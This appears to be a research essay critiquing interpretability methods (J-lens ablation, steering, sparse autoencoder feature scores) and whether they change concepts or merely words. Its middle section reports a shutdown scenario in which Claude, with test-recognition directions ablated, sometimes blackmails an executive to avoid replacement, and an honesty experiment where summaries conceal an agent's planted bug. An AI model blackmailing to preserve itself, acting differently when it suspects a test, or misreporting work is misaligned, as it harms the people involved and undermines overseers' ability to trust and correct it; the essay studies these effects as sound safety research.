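In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the user's message, and began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. In most trials, the model then named the injected word. "Lightning" didn't appear in the reply before the point where the model had to name the thought. The researchers conclude that the direction makes a concept available for the model to report, rather than constantly pushing it to say the word.

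The timing rules out a strong push towards saying "lightning", but a weaker one would produce the same pattern. Most positions in a sentence allow only a few plausible next words, so a moderate push won't make the model say "lightning" there. When the model has to name a thought, almost any noun fits, so a small push could be enough. One could test this by injecting "lightning" and then making an unrelated request that is just as open, such as asking for any noun. If "lightning" came up as often as it does when the model names a thought, the injection would only be making the model more likely to say the word.

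An independent experimenter ran a similar test on Llama-3.3-70B and found that a "yes" is poor evidence that the model detected a concept. Random directions within the strongest part of the J-lens raised the probability of "yes" to between 0.077 and 0.095, while the corresponding parts of real concept vectors raised it only to 0.038. He therefore checked whether the model named the concept instead.

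He also found that a word can become much more likely without the model reporting it. He injected only the part of each concept vector that lay outside the strongest J-lens directions. On neutral text, this raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1, depending on the settings, but the model never named the concept. A rise of 13.7 makes a word almost 900,000 times as likely, though a word that starts at one in a billion stays below one in a thousand. He chose the boundary between the two parts after trying several, and with an earlier choice the model had named the concept from the outer part about half the time, so it's unclear how well the result would hold for new concepts.

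### Removing "France" can make a model say "France"

The clearest case against a pure word effect comes from an experiment in which removing a word's direction made the model more likely to say that word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that implied something without naming it. One mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a country that the sentence did not describe. The researchers then ablated the J-lens direction for the implied concept, "France" in this case, in either the early or the late part of the range where the lens is informative:

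| Layers ablated (last layer = 100) | Asked to name the country | Asked to name a different country |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | still says "France" | says "France" by mistake about five times as often |
| 75–92 | less likely to say "France" | even less likely to say "France" than before |

In the late layers, removing the direction makes the word less likely whatever the task, as the word account predicts. In the early layers, the model seems to need the direction to identify what to avoid. It could still name the country without the direction, so that information must also have been present in another form. Ablating the direction for another concept in the same category, at equal strength, increased the mistakes much less.

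These results also show why the choice of layers matters. Ablating a direction throughout the middle and late layers changes both how the model uses the concept internally and how likely it is to say the concept's name, so an experimenter can't tell from this experiment alone which change caused the result.

### Did the model stop suspecting a test, or stop saying so?

This problem affects an important AI safety result. In a well-known test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. While Claude read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for about 30 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation", "benchmark" and "testing", at every position in layers 38–92. They ran six versions of the scenario, each 30 times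 with the ablation and 30 times without it.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The researchers conclude that the model behaved well only partly because it recognised the test, since in most runs with the ablation it still rejected blackmail on ethical grounds.

Nanda objects that the ablation may only have stopped the model from saying certain words. Claude reasons in writing before it acts, so if it writes that this is clearly a test of its ethics, that sentence will influence what follows. Keeping the model from writing such words might therefore have reduced the talk of testing and changed its decisions without affecting what it had recognised. The objection is serious because the ablation included the late layers, where removing a direction simply makes the model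 less likely to output the corresponding word.

Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to the 7% seen after ablation, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be only about 2%. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and they come from only six prompts. The runs in which the unaltered Claude didn't mention a test may also differ from those in which ablation kept it silent. In the unaltered runs, for example, it may have rejected blackmail so quickly that it never discussed the situation.

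Another possible explanation is that the ablation damaged the model's reasoning in general, since runs with the ablation were compared only with runs without it. Removing 30 unrelated directions of similar strength would help rule this out.

An experiment on honesty has a better control but leaves the same question open. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, by asking it to summarise an agent's progress from transcripts in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. Claude's dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards.

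Ablating 176 directions for words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22, undoing most of the improvement. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so general damage can't easily explain the result. But admitting a fabrication may require words like "honestly" and "truth" more than writing a misleading summary does. If so, making those words harder to say would mainly affect the trained model, whether or not it changed how that model assessed the situation.

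Suppressing a word can also change the model's reasoning. In a broader experiment, the researchers ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to protect what it was about to say. Accuracy on multi-step questions still fell sharply, to near zero in the strongest version. Claude coped much better with maths problems when it could write out the steps. A model that reasons in writing may likewise keep the conclusion "this is a test" partly in its text, so stopping it from writing that sentence would remove part of its reasoning.

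### Features that read and features that act

Sparse autoencoder features raise the question in another form. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, and then expect it to produce the same concept when they amplify it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this assumption on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens to each feature's direction and took its top 20 tokens. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that are on this list. Its output score measures how far amplifying the feature promotes the best-placed token from the list after the neutral words "In my experience,":

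$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}$$

For a token at the top of the ranking, $P$ is almost exactly its probability. A feature in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list had an output score of 0.81, so amplifying it gave one hair-related token about an 81% probability of coming next. Its input score was 0. Amplifying the feature moderately led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

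A feature in layer 8 showed the reverse pattern. It was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". The effect is still tied to a word, but to one the model reads rather than one it writes. Few of the features studied scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third.

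In the layers between, most features scored low on both. These features could still affect the model, because both scores count only tokens from the feature's own list. A feature that made a model treat an email as fake without making it write "fake" would get a low output score. The main measure of successful steering has the same limitation. It counts how many of the 20 listed tokens appear in the generated text, so features with high output scores would be expected to do better on it, as they did. The work shows how to find features that promote their own words, but these may not be features that change a concept.

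Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. This measure depends less on particular words. They report that keeping only features with high output scores improves steering two- to threefold, but that figure comes from comparing their results with those in the original benchmark paper. In their own runs, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (21%). The filter also drops concepts whose features score badly, so the average after filtering covers an easier set. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

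What activates a feature can also differ in meaning from what the feature promotes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language-model agent describe both ends of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B and refine its descriptions by experiment. For 215 features, both descriptions passed the tests. In 70.7% of these, the two ends had different meanings:

| Active on | Promotes when amplified |
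|---|---|
| tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| currencies | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" |
| eligibility for a programme | "apply", "file" |
| "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" |
| "progress" | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

Most of the differences follow a recognisable association, such as the one between tourism and destinations. For about 7% of the 215 features, including the one for "progress", the researchers found no supported connection. Amplifying the "alone" feature to make a model write about solitude would produce expressions of disgust instead.

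Liu and colleagues then used descriptions of both ends to choose features for steering 500 AxBench concepts. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, the scores were 23.2% higher than with no selection and 30.5% higher than with selection by output score. These figures imply that selecting by output score did slightly worse than not selecting at all. The test used one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't contradict the gains on the larger model, but it suggests that the output score isn't a dependable guide.

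Choosing features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour is unreliable. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction often steered about equally well. Several features may therefore have the same effect, and ranking by activity can miss some.

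### A written score and the trait it stands for

In 2026, an independent researcher found sparse autoencoder features that tracked a symbol for a trait. He had trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, on prompts that began with five personality scores, such as 0.94 for neuroticism, followed by replies in the matching style. Some features had correlations of around 0.9 with the neuroticism score. Amplifying these features had little or no reliable effect on the model's behaviour, although he had first thought that they controlled its personality.

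He then built a direction by comparing prompts that expressed a trait strongly with prompts that expressed it weakly. Adding this direction did change the personality that a judge saw in the replies. He ranked all the features by how closely they lined up with it:

| Features | Average alignment | Median rank | Among the top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the written neuroticism score | 0.027 | 7,695 | 0 |
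| Distinguish anxious from calm text | 0.158 | 70 | 11 |

Across four layers, the alignment of the score-reading features was 0.91–1.18 times the chance level, compared with about 5–7 times for the other group. The researcher suggests that the model reads the number, translates it into a trait, and then changes its style.

Two details limit what the comparison can show. The features in the second row and the steering direction both came from contrasts between strong and weak expressions of the trait, so they should align somewhat by construction. Also, across 90 replies, the written neuroticism score had almost no correlation with the judge's rating of neuroticism (−0.015). If the score didn't affect the model's style, there is no reason to expect the features that read it to affect style either. Training may have formed these features without fully connecting them to the model's behaviour.

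The pattern isn't universal. For refusal, 13 of the features that detected the relevant prompts were among the top 32 for the steering direction. Subtracting that direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 90%. A test on formality with Gemma 2 2B found the same separation between number and style, but steering had only a small effect and failed in one condition. All of this is one author's work on two small models, and he calls the attempt to generalise preliminary. Still, it gives an example of a feature that follows the symbol for a property very accurately but is useless for changing the property.

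Conversely, function vectors can make a model carry out a task even though their top vocabulary tokens are mostly meaningless. In both cases, the words associated with a direction are a poor guide to its effects.

### Testing the consequences without the word

A better test would steer the concept while taking the word out of play. For the blackmail scenario, researchers could remove the internal directions, forbid the words in the output, or do both. Forbidding a word means setting its probability to zero at the final step, which leaves the activations that produced it unchanged. The two explanations predict different results:

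| Condition | If only the words matter | If internal recognition also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Words forbidden | blackmail rises as much as after the ablation | blackmail rises less, or not at all |
| Words forbidden and directions removed | no further rise | a further rise |
| Words forbidden and unrelated directions removed | no further rise | no further rise |

The model could get around the ban with phrases like "staged" or "too convenient", so the researchers would have to check its reasoning for paraphrases. They could also limit the ablation to the early layers, where removing "France" didn't stop the model from saying the word. Or they could have the model choose an action without writing any reasoning first, so that no sentence about a test could influence the choice.

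With short questions, it is easier to offer answers that don't include the steered word than to forbid the model from saying it. Suppose a model reads a note saying "The pharmacy is on Mill Street" and is asked whether the pharmacy is on Mill Street or Bridge Street, the only two possible locations. The model answers with a letter, and the letter assigned to each street varies between prompts. Researchers add a direction for "false" at the end of the note. If the model now treats the note as false, it should choose Bridge Street, even though neither "false" nor any related word is a possible answer.

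The direction might instead push the model away from whichever street the note mentions. A second note, "The pharmacy is not on Mill Street", can distinguish these cases. Treating this note as false should move the choice towards Mill Street, while a push away from the street it mentions would still favour Bridge Street. Adding the same direction to an unrelated note about the weather should leave the choice unchanged.
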